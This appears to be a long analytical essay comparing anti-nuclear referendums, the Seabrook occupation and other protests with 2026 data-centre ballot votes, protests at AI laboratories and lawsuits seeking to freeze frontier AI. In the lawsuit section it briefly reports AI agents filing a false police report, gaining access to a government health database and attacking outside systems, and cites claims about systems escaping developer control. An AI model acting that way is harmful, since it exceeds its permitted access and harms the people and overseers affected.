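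| 12 years | 12% | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion |

At the higher interest rate, six extra years of construction added more to the cost than the rise in the rate did. Campaigners who contested licences could add to the delay, as could new safety rules and the utilities' own mistakes, so the protests and the economics were never wholly separate. Protest had much more effect in the late 1970s than it would have had when interest rates were low.

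Comparing places helps separate the effect of referendums from other causes. Utilities in the states that rejected limits in 1976 never finished a reactor ordered after the vote, so defeating a referendum did not save the industry. Sweden voted for a phase-out but went from six working reactors to twelve within five years, because every option on the ballot except the fastest let builders finish the remaining reactors. The Swedish government later forced two reactors to close. Owners shut four more between 2015 and 2020, blaming low electricity prices and a tax on reactors.

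Votes were decisive in Austria, Italy and Sacramento, where the plants were publicly owned. Austrian state companies owned Zwentendorf, the Italian state owned the national utility, and Sacramento's customers owned Rancho Seco through an elected board. Even in Sacramento, costs helped the plant's opponents, because the reactor had broken down so often that customers were paying much higher bills for a plant that ran less than half the time. Frontier AI developers have no elected board, so voters can influence them only through laws, permits and the prices developers pay for what they buy.

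### Reversals and the climate

Swedish politicians agreed in 2009 to allow replacements for old reactors, and in 2023 parliament changed its energy target from "renewable" to "fossil-free", which leaves room for nuclear power. Italy's government tried to return to nuclear power in 2008, and its industry minister put the cost of having abandoned it at more than €50 billion. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan, but a later government drafted a law in 2025 to bring reactors back. California's legislature voted in 2022 to keep the state's last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, open past its planned closure.

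Critics of these referendums now point to the carbon dioxide that reactors would have avoided. Austrian utilities built the Dürnrohr power station beside the unused plant at Zwentendorf to use its power lines, and ran it on coal and gas. If Zwentendorf had run about 80 per cent of the time, it would have produced nearly 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A coal plant with the same output would have released between 4 and 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly a twentieth of Austria's emissions. Dürnrohr's emissions were lower because it burned some gas and generated less electricity.

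Few Austrians had heard of global warming in 1978, so the voters can hardly be blamed for ignoring it. Campaigners who claim credit for the decline of nuclear power also take on responsibility for the emissions from fossil fuels burned in its place, and the more their votes achieved, the larger their share. If rising costs would have stopped most plants anyway, the campaigners deserve much less of both the credit and the blame. Supporters of a successful AI pause would likewise be responsible for any medicines or cheaper services it delayed, and nobody could measure that loss at the time of the vote.

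### The data-centre votes of 3 November 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres that day and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters declined to add a review step for some industrial projects.

More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, counted 21 across 18 municipalities, all of which voted against the developers. Ohioans had rejected statewide limits on nuclear power by a wide margin in 1976, but the data-centre votes concerned sites a few miles from voters' homes. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the main reasons for opposition as electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy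 about the projects.

The measures varied a good deal in strictness.

| Type of rule | Example | Vote in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Size cap | Trenton, Ohio: no data centre above 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Lower size cap | Urbana, Ohio: none above 7.5 megawatts | 77% |
| Complete ban | Granville, Ohio | 82% |
| Public vote on large projects | Grove City, Ohio: any project of 50 acres, or above set limits on power or water | 54.6% |
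| Conditions for tax breaks | Perry, Ohio: developers must post a bond to back their promises on jobs and revenue | 87% |

The most common cap is 25 megawatts. It allows the ordinary data centres that banks, hospitals and universities use but excludes "hyperscale" campuses, the very large sites that companies such as Meta, Google and Amazon build for AI. Critics quoted by National Law Review doubt that the number has a clear technical basis. Other places chose a moratorium, which stops approvals for a fixed time, in some cases 180 days, while officials write permanent rules. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a ten-year ban in Kansas on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can lift it.

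Few of these rules affect buildings already under way. Under the doctrine of *vested rights*, a developer with final approval may finish under the old rules, though many states also require the developer to have begun spending money in reliance on that approval. Trenton's organisers hope to keep out an 18-building Amazon campus, but a four-building one under construction nearby will probably go ahead. California's 1976 law similarly exempted reactors that utilities had already started, and four large ones opened in the state during the 1980s.

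A group called Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution to cap data centres at 25 megawatts. It fell short of the 413,000 valid signatures it needed for the 2026 ballot (The Vindicator, *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures*, 2026) and is now aiming for November 2027. By mid-November it had about 150,000 signatures (WVXU, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, 2026). The state requires signatures equal to a tenth of the votes cast for governor, so high turnout in 2026 raised the requirement to about 459,000. To meet a deadline around the end of June, the group needs some 41,000 signatures a month, about twice its pace so far, and some of those it collects will be invalid.

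A statewide measure would also face a different electorate. Eleven Ohio communities approved bans on 3 November, with an average of 73 per cent in favour, but residents there had already organised, often against a particular project. Statewide, 55 per cent of adults oppose data centres in their communities and 57 per cent support legal restrictions and caps, according to an Ohio Northern University poll cited by FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). An industry with a large advertising budget could erase a lead of that size. Money did not help the industry in the local votes, though. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent opponents by about 100 to 1 across the country. Mother Jones repeats this figure without independent support.

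Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, proposes a conditional moratorium instead. According to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*, developers could build if they paid all their utility costs, provided good union jobs and used previously developed sites that had lost jobs. Austin Baurichter of Conserve Ohio calls this "political doublespeak" and wants at least a full 12-month halt. His complaint is reasonable, since a rich company can meet Acton's conditions by paying more. California's utilities could not meet the waste condition that way, because the solution depended on the federal government.

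### Why the counts differ

The figure of 41 covers only 3 November, while *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a tally by the elections website Ballotpedia of at least 50 measures during the whole year. Voters had decided 47 of these and favoured limits in 46. The year's other votes included one in Port Washington, Wisconsin, in April, and one in Monterey Park, California, where a complete ban passed with 88 per cent of the vote, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Two more states had votes scheduled for December. Six measures before November and three still to come would account for the difference between 41 and 50.

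FOX 2 Detroit, using a consultancy's research, reports that voters approved 44 restrictive measures in November. WOWO (2026) also gives 44, out of 47, with two results outstanding. Neither outlet explains what it included, but Ohio's total is the same in every count, so the extra measures must come from other states. The figure of 40 "moratoriums" from Totoni and colleagues is probably the 40 restrictive results, most of which were not moratoriums. Ohio's 21 measures come from 18 communities because Wilmington voted separately on four parcels of land. The 21 exclude the recall votes, in which Piqua removed three commissioners and Urbana removed its mayor.

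Officials have also adopted moratoriums themselves. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported at least 76 attempts by local governments nationwide, while Rogelberg gives 125 in force in Ohio alone. Route Fifty acknowledges that its tally is incomplete. The New Republic's claim that ten states "all voted to ban" data centres is wrong, because no state held a statewide vote and places such as Perry and Grove City will still allow large projects on certain terms.

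### Do local limits slow AI or move it?

A data-centre company that loses a site in one Ohio town can look in the next township, another state or another country. It can move more easily than a nuclear utility could, because the utility had to build where power lines could reach its customers. Someone in Trenton can use a model trained and run in Texas. Italy had a smaller version of this problem after its 1987 referendums, when it imported electricity from France, much of it nuclear.

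A 25-megawatt cap would also still allow large training runs. By the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, a site just under the cap could hold about 25,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed for hidden clusters, those chips would reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bills, in less than five days. A town could therefore ban hyperscale campuses and still host a training run that those bills would stop.

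Local limits could still slow AI if enough places adopted them at once. Developers need land with a power connection, and finding another site can take years. National Law Review notes that facilities with approvals and power are becoming more valuable as new ones get harder to build. Higher rents would make computing more expensive, much as delays did for reactors, but the largest AI companies can pay more than anyone else. Brad Tietz of the industry group Data Center Coalition says there are "a lot of questions" about Ohio's appeal as a place to build. He is lobbying against tighter rules, so his remark is weak evidence that developers will build less overall.

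State laws would be much harder to avoid than town rules, but governors have so far been cautious. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) listed moratorium bills in several states as of June. Maine's bill, which would have halted sites above 20 megawatts until November 2027, came closest to becoming law, but the governor vetoed it. Canary Media had expected it to become the first such law (*Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, 2026). Even a statewide ban would mostly move construction elsewhere unless the other states with spare power copied it. So far the votes have probably redirected AI development and raised its costs slightly, without slowing the best-funded developers.

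### Would these voters support a halt to AI?

In Austria's referendum, Lower Austria, where the Zwentendorf plant stands, narrowly voted to start it. Vorarlberg, at the opposite end of the country, voted 84 per cent against. Local politics explains some of the gap, but Austrians who lived hundreds of kilometres away were evidently objecting to more than the nuisance of living near the plant. Opposition to data centres is also widespread. The director of the institute behind the Ohio Northern University poll told FOX 2 Detroit that opinion hardly differed between cities, suburbs and farming areas. But that poll, like Gallup's national one, asked people about data centres in their own areas, so it does not show how many would object to a distant site.

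The leaders of the local campaigns disagree about AI. According to WOWO, Angela Huffman, who organised against a project in Upper Sandusky, does not oppose AI in general but thinks the industry has given too little weight to local communities. Baurichter said in an interview for "The State of Ohio" that he would "gladly relinquish" part of his internet connection to protect drinking water, so he might support a halt to AI for the same reason.

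Most voters probably fall between them. National polls find that most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and a majority of people who voted against a data centre may well agree. But the ballots did not include that question, and a town with a 25-megawatt cap can keep every AI service it already uses. If developers paid for their own power and used less water, some opponents would have no further complaint. After the election one industry group, Infrastructure for America, announced a voluntary pledge to avoid straining local power and water. Companies could keep that pledge while training larger models, just as governments kept testing nuclear weapons by moving the tests underground.

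Some Sacramento voters wanted to close Rancho Seco because they feared an accident, and others because their bills had soared. Closing the reactor satisfied both groups. Closing a data-centre site would satisfy a voter worried about water but do almost nothing for one worried about extinction from AI. Campaigners would need a measure that serves both, such as a rule that no operator may open a large site without paying its full power costs and letting independent inspectors see what it trains there. Many towns would lack the power to enforce the inspections, and a court might treat that requirement as regulation of AI models rather than of land. A state would have a better chance, especially if it could give an economic reason, as California did.

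### What users, workers and investors would lose

Electricity from a reactor was easy to replace. Austrians who voted against Zwentendorf still had power, and the plant's share of their bills was hard to see. AI services have no equally good substitute, though under a pause on new models, most users would lose only future improvements. But if a limit on data centres stopped computing capacity from growing while demand kept rising, companies would have to raise prices, ration use or serve their most profitable customers first, and people who rely on free chatbots would notice before banks did.

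Construction workers would most clearly lose from a pause. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says data centres supported 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025 and added $9.1 billion to its economy. The jobs figure includes temporary construction work. The chamber's foundation also counts $40 billion of past and planned investment through 2030, though some of that would go ahead under vested rights. A pause might help other workers by giving those whose jobs AI threatens more time to adapt.

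Local bans would reduce competition for owners of data centres that are already running and let them charge more, so these owners might quietly welcome the bans. Investors who paid for future growth would lose heavily from a halt to new models. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which depends on its products continuing to improve and spread, whereas the Zwentendorf nuclear plant cost its owners about €1.4 billion in today's money. The AI companies therefore have far more to spend on defeating a referendum than the utilities did, and their shareholders include employees and ordinary savers who vote.

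Investors turned against nuclear power without a referendum when they stopped expecting to be repaid. In 1983 a group of public utilities in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two unfinished reactors. AI could lose its investors in the same way if revenue disappointed them, but campaigners have little control over that. They have more influence over liability for accidents. Proposition 15 would have made reactor owners liable for the full cost of an accident, at a time when federal law capped the total at $560 million. A similar rule for frontier developers would not stop any training run by itself, but it would make investors and insurers look harder at the risks.

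The referendum strategy only partly applies to AI. Voters will restrict a profitable industry when the cost falls mainly on companies and the remedy is local, and the votes of November 2026 are stronger evidence of this than anything in the nuclear record. No vote has yet asked people to give up better AI. The most promising state ballot question would follow California's indirect example by making approval of new large data centres depend on a safety condition that the companies say they can already meet.

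## Protesting companies: from Seabrook to the AI laboratories

Referendums restrict a company by changing the law. Campaigners can also press a company directly, and then public support matters less than what the company stands to lose. A president who ignores a march may lose votes, whereas the directors of a utility or an AI developer worry about costs and about whether lenders, regulators, customers and staff will keep cooperating. Protesters can raise costs by causing delay, and a regulator, court or insurer can stop a project outright, even one that most people support.

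Opponents of nuclear power tried nearly all of these routes, most famously at Seabrook, on the coast of New Hampshire.

### The occupation of Seabrook

In the early 1970s the Public Service Company of New Hampshire, the state's largest utility, planned two reactors at Seabrook, which it expected to cost just under $1 billion in total. Opponents first fought the plan through hearings and lawsuits. After federal regulators approved construction in the summer of 1976, some opponents founded the Clamshell Alliance to block it in person. They admired a 1975 protest in West Germany, where thousands of farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl for months. The Wyhl plant was never built.

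Members of the Alliance organised into groups of ten to twenty, and everyone had to take non-violence training before joining an occupation. They made decisions by consensus, so a few people could block a proposal that most supported.

Police arrested 18 people at the first occupation of the Seabrook site in August 1976 and about 180 at the second. On 30 April 1977 some 2,000 people walked onto the site and set up camp. The next day police arrested 1,414 of them. Many refused bail, and the state held them in National Guard armouries for almost two weeks while reporters interviewed them. Construction soon resumed, but the local planning dispute had become national news. Campaigners in California and on Long Island formed alliances on the same model.

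The Alliance planned a larger occupation for June 1978. The state's attorney general offered it a legal rally on the site instead, provided everyone left afterwards. Many local members, who had to live beside the plant and its builders, wanted to accept. Others, many of them from Boston, thought a rally with the state's permission would achieve nothing. The coordinating committee accepted without the consensus that the Alliance's rules required.

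Up to 20,000 people came to the rally, about ten times as many as had joined the occupation, and they left on time. But the Alliance never recovered from the quarrel. The dissenters formed their own group, which believed that cutting a fence was not violence. In October 1979 it brought about 2,000 people to the site to break through the fences, and police drove them back with clubs and tear gas.

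### What delayed and bankrupted the project

Lawyers stopped work at Seabrook for longer than the occupiers did. A small local group, the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, objected that the reactors would release warm water into the sea, and a court told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reconsider its approval of the cooling system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore suspended the construction permit days after the 1978 rally. Even that halt lasted only about three weeks, because the EPA approved the cooling system again.

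Customers did the company more lasting damage. It had begun charging them for the plant before construction was finished. Governor Meldrim Thomson defended the charge, and in November 1978 he lost to Hugh Gallen, who opposed it. The legislature banned such charges the following year, so the company had to borrow and could not recover its costs until a reactor produced electricity. It stopped work on the second reactor in 1984.

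The company finished the first reactor in 1986 but could not run it. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had begun requiring an emergency plan for everyone within about ten miles of a plant. At Seabrook that area reached into Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, refused after Chernobyl to submit a plan. The company was still paying interest on the idle reactor when New Hampshire's highest court ruled, in January 1988, that the ban on early charges also barred an emergency rate increase. Two days later the company filed for bankruptcy, the first large American utility to do so since the Depression.

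Seabrook received its full licence in March 1990 despite the bankruptcy, and it still runs. The commission had changed its rules in 1987 to let utilities write emergency plans themselves, on the assumption that officials would help in a real accident. The one reactor cost about $6.5 billion, more than six times the original estimate for two.

The occupiers deserve some credit for the second reactor's cancellation, because they had made Seabrook an election issue before electric bills went up. It is hard to say how much, since voters who resented paying for a plant that produced no electricity would probably have opposed it without the occupation.

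### Shoreham and Diablo Canyon

Two other American plants help to separate the effects of arrests from those of official refusal.

| Plant | Largest mass arrest | Officials and the evacuation plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabrook, New Hampshire | 1,414 (1977) | New Hampshire cooperated; Massachusetts refused | One reactor opened in 1990, the other cancelled |
| Shoreham, New York | About 600 (1979) | County and state both refused | Finished, never operated commercially |
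| Diablo Canyon, California | About 1,900 (1981) | County drew up a plan | Both reactors opened in the mid-1980s |

Shoreham, on Long Island, had fewer arrests than the other plants, yet it was the one that never opened. Most people on Long Island could escape by road only through New York City. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that no evacuation could work, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The Long Island Lighting Company wrote its own evacuation plan and won a federal licence in April 1989, but by then it had agreed to give up the plant. The state took it over for one dollar and let the company recover most of its losses through higher electricity bills. Cuomo could block the evacuation plan, and he could also offer the company a deal because the state controlled what it could charge.

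The largest blockade was at Diablo Canyon, where the Abalone Alliance tried to keep workers out for two weeks in September 1981. Police made about 1,900 arrests, and work continued. As the blockade was ending, an engineer at the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, found that builders had used the wrong drawings for some of the supports meant to protect the plant in an earthquake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended the licence, and the repairs and checks that followed took years. The engineer found the error through his ordinary work, not because of the blockade, though the blockade may have made it harder to play down.

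At all three American sites, the long delays came from bodies whose approval the owner needed. Three plants cannot establish a general rule, however, and the occupation at Wyhl did contribute to a cancellation.

### The boycott of General Electric

Antinuclear campaigners also tried to pressure a company through its customers. In 1986 the American group Infact, which had earlier led a boycott of Nestlé over baby formula, asked people to stop buying from General Electric until it gave up nuclear weapons work. That work included running a federal plant in Florida that made neutron generators, which help to set off a warhead. GE also sold light bulbs and refrigerators, which ordinary shoppers could boycott. Infact lobbied hospitals as well, because GE lost more money when one hospital bought its scanner elsewhere than when thousands of households switched to another brand of light bulb. Infact's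 film about GE's weapons plants, *Deadly Deception*, won an Academy Award in 1992.

GE stopped running the Florida plant that year and agreed to sell its aerospace business to Martin Marietta, another contractor, for about $3 billion. Infact declared victory in 1993 and ended the boycott. GE had good commercial reasons to sell, because military budgets were falling after the Cold War and other companies were leaving the business. The sales it lost to the boycott were small compared with its revenue of around $60 billion a year, though the bad publicity may have made the decision to sell easier.

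The sale did not reduce the number of warheads. Martin Marietta also took over the Florida plant, and the work continued. A boycott can persuade one company to leave a business without stopping others from entering it, and this limitation matters even more for AI.

### Why an AI developer is harder to stop

Seabrook's owner was a private company, so private ownership alone does not protect AI developers from campaigners. The more important differences between utilities and AI developers are in what they depend on.

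| | Seabrook's owner | A frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One plant that it could not move | Offices, plus data centres in many places |
| Permission | Federal licences for building and operating | No licence needed to train a model |
| Money | Loans, repaid only once the plant ran | Sales of existing products, and investors expecting growth |
| Customers | Local households with no other supplier | People who can switch to a rival in minutes |
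| Staff | Builders whom it could replace | A small number of researchers whom rivals want to hire |
| Accidents | Federal law capped its liability | No federal cap of that kind |

The first three rows favour the AI developer. Blocking its front door does not interrupt a training run in another state. Delay still hurts the developer, mainly by letting rivals get ahead, so a protest that slows one company helps the others. The last three rows show some openings for campaigners. Researchers can threaten to leave, and customers can leave more easily than New Hampshire's households could leave their utility. Insurers can refuse to cover a danger that nobody knows how to price.

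### Protests at the laboratories

Protests outside AI companies have been small. The table lists the best-known ones and what they won.

| Action | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI blocks OpenAI's doors, February 2025 | A small group | One organiser jailed |
| PauseAI at Google DeepMind, London, June 2025 | A few dozen | No admission from Google |
| Hunger strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind, September 2025 | A handful | No reply from Anthropic; a conditional remark from DeepMind's chief executive months later |
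| Stop the AI Race march, San Francisco, March 2026 | About 200 | No company made the promise marchers wanted |
| Anthropic's stock market debut, November 2026 | Over 100 in San Francisco, about 30 in New York | About eight arrests; the shares rose |

PauseAI chose a narrow complaint for its DeepMind protest. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies had pledged to be open about their safety testing. Google later released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and the protesters held a mock trial over what they saw as a broken promise. Only a few dozen people protested, but their complaint was one that politicians could support, and sixty British parliamentarians made it in an open letter in August 2025. Google insisted that it had kept its commitments.

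Michaël Trazzi found one-day protests of this kind frustrating. He told Transformer that he joined the DeepMind hunger strike because companies respond to people who come every day and are "actually being annoying". Elliot Callender had a similar theory about his strike at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying it would be "bad press" for the company if he had to continue for 40 days or more. He planned to go to OpenAI next and asked Californians to call their governor, which suggests he did not expect Anthropic to give in by itself.

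Stop AI's members have gone furthest in breaking the law. On 22 February 2025 they chained and padlocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of them. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that police told them they could protest on the pavement a few feet away, and that they refused to move. The police cut the chain. The blockade probably kept few people from work, because it was a Saturday.

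Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first of them to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyers argued necessity, that she had broken the law to prevent a greater harm, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for her. The jury convicted her on all four counts in June 2026. The judge dismissed one, interference with a business, on free speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He also ordered her to stay 20 yards from OpenAI's offices.

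NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* mentions that Kaufmyn had been jailed briefly before, over causes that included nuclear disarmament. Her supporters compare her to Rosa Parks. But one person in jail for a week has little of the effect of more than a thousand people filling New Hampshire's armouries, and only about 20 supporters came to the press conference after her sentencing. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the group was turning from companies to City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies", which Seabrook's opponents also had to learn.

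Britain's Pull the Plug has a closer link to an experienced protest movement. Transformer reports that Frieda Lurken, one of the group's two founders, also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug's London march with PauseAI in February 2026 passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google and briefly stopped traffic. None of the companies changed anything in response.

### Customers and investors

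The largest boycott of an AI company so far was the QuitGPT campaign of early 2026, which asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It began with anger at a donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a committee supporting Donald Trump, and grew when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Many people deleted the app. Within days Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked sloppy, and OpenAI added wording against using its models to spy on Americans within the United States.

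That was a quick concession from a very large company, and critics inside OpenAI probably helped win it. But many of the customers who left went to Claude, which became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and Anthropic was training frontier models too. The boycott punished OpenAI for its contracts, but it could not have slowed AI unless people gave up every leading model at once. GE's customers, by contrast, could buy light bulbs from a company with no part in nuclear weapons.

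Investors deserted nuclear utilities in the 1980s, and protesters tried to reach AI investors on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, joined the rally outside the company's headquarters, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police arrested four people for blocking the lobby doors, including Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI.

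In New York, a smaller group sat down in front of the Nasdaq exchange, and police arrested four there too. Their main argument was financial. HeadTopics' *Times Square protesters arrested* quotes an organiser who warned that pension funds would buy Anthropic shares without most workers knowing. The argument is promising because pension holdings give people who never use AI a stake in the company's risks. Buyers ignored the argument that day, and the shares rose by more than 30 per cent. According to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, Anthropic raised about $81 billion, roughly five times what Seabrook cost after adjusting for inflation.

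### The lawsuit of 12 November

The most ambitious attempt to stop the companies is the lawsuit by Public Citizen, Irreplaceable's education fund and two other groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The injunction Athrappully describes would keep each company from going beyond its current best model, which is close to an AI freeze for the leading American developers.

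The claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices of any kind and so lets a plaintiff rely on duties found in other laws. The complaint lists five such practices, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- using AI to improve AI
- developing systems that match or exceed human intelligence
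- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call all this a public nuisance, the kind of claim that governments have used against polluters.

Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes very badly, and Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. It also describes recent incidents in which AI agents filed a false report with the Philadelphia police and gained access to an Australian government health database. The incidents are the stronger part of the case because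 breaking into a computer is usually unlawful. An executive's fear about future systems does not show that selling today's systems is unlawful.

As private parties, the plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves. That is presumably why they say they have had to divert resources from other work, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The companies will probably reply that legislators have already chosen to regulate frontier AI by requiring disclosure rather than a halt. A judge would also have to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another, which has been a problem for every draft of a pause.

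By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. Even if the suit eventually fails, it could be useful, because the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about safety if it survives the first motions.

State governments come closer to the role that Dukakis and Cuomo played. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued in October, seeking penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values. After Florida's filing OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models, but it had also just learned that its agents had attacked outside systems, so the motion may have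 had little to do with the pause. The two governors had an easier task, since they only had to refuse to take part in a plan and did not need to convince a judge.

Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate suit with the opposite accusation, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company illegally agreed to slow AI down. If the suit succeeded, companies that wanted to pause together would need a law to protect them.

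### Do disruptive tactics help or hurt?

Sociologists call the most confrontational part of a movement its *radical flank*, and they disagree about how it affects the rest of the movement. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, found in a series of experiments that people who read about protesters blocking roads or damaging property supported the protesters' movement less. These readers thought the behaviour immoral and did not identify with the protesters.

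In experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), support for a moderate group rose when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect. Evidence from a real protest points the same way. Researchers including Markus Ostarek and Cathy Rogers surveyed the same Britons before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022, and support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. The rise was small, and several of the researchers worked for Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest partly to help protesters.

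Rogers told Transformer that Insulate Britain, which also blocked roads, was unpopular and declared its own campaign a failure, but that moderate groups already working on home insulation found it easier to get policies adopted afterwards.

All of this depends on the public telling the groups apart. Drivers knew of Friends of the Earth long before protesters blocked motorways in 2022. But few people could explain how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, so a blockade by one may count against both. The researcher Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement partly because he expects serious organisations to suffer for the behaviour of people they can't control.

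Violence makes this worse. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat, and Transformer reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house before dawn, setting fire to a gate, and then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan with attempted murder, and police found a document on him about humanity's "impending extinction", according to Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

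PauseAI had to explain that the suspect had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call for violence. He had no role in the group, which forbids its members to break the law even peacefully. An open forum cannot screen everyone who reads warnings that the world is about to end. The Clamshell Alliance could at least require everyone who joined an occupation to have training and belong to a small group of people who knew them. AI campaigns that plan civil disobedience should copy that rule, whatever they think of occupations.

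Direct pressure on companies mostly does not carry over to AI as a way to stop development. Protests, boycotts and staff pressure can win narrow concessions, such as better wording in a contract, but Shoreham closed because its owner needed permission from officials who would not give it, and nobody has that power over a training run. Campaigners would do better to ask a state to create that power. They can point to Anthropic's warning to investors, cited in the complaint, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A state could require developers to hold insurance or post a bond against such an incident before they train a larger model, so that companies that call the risk manageable would have to convince an insurer.
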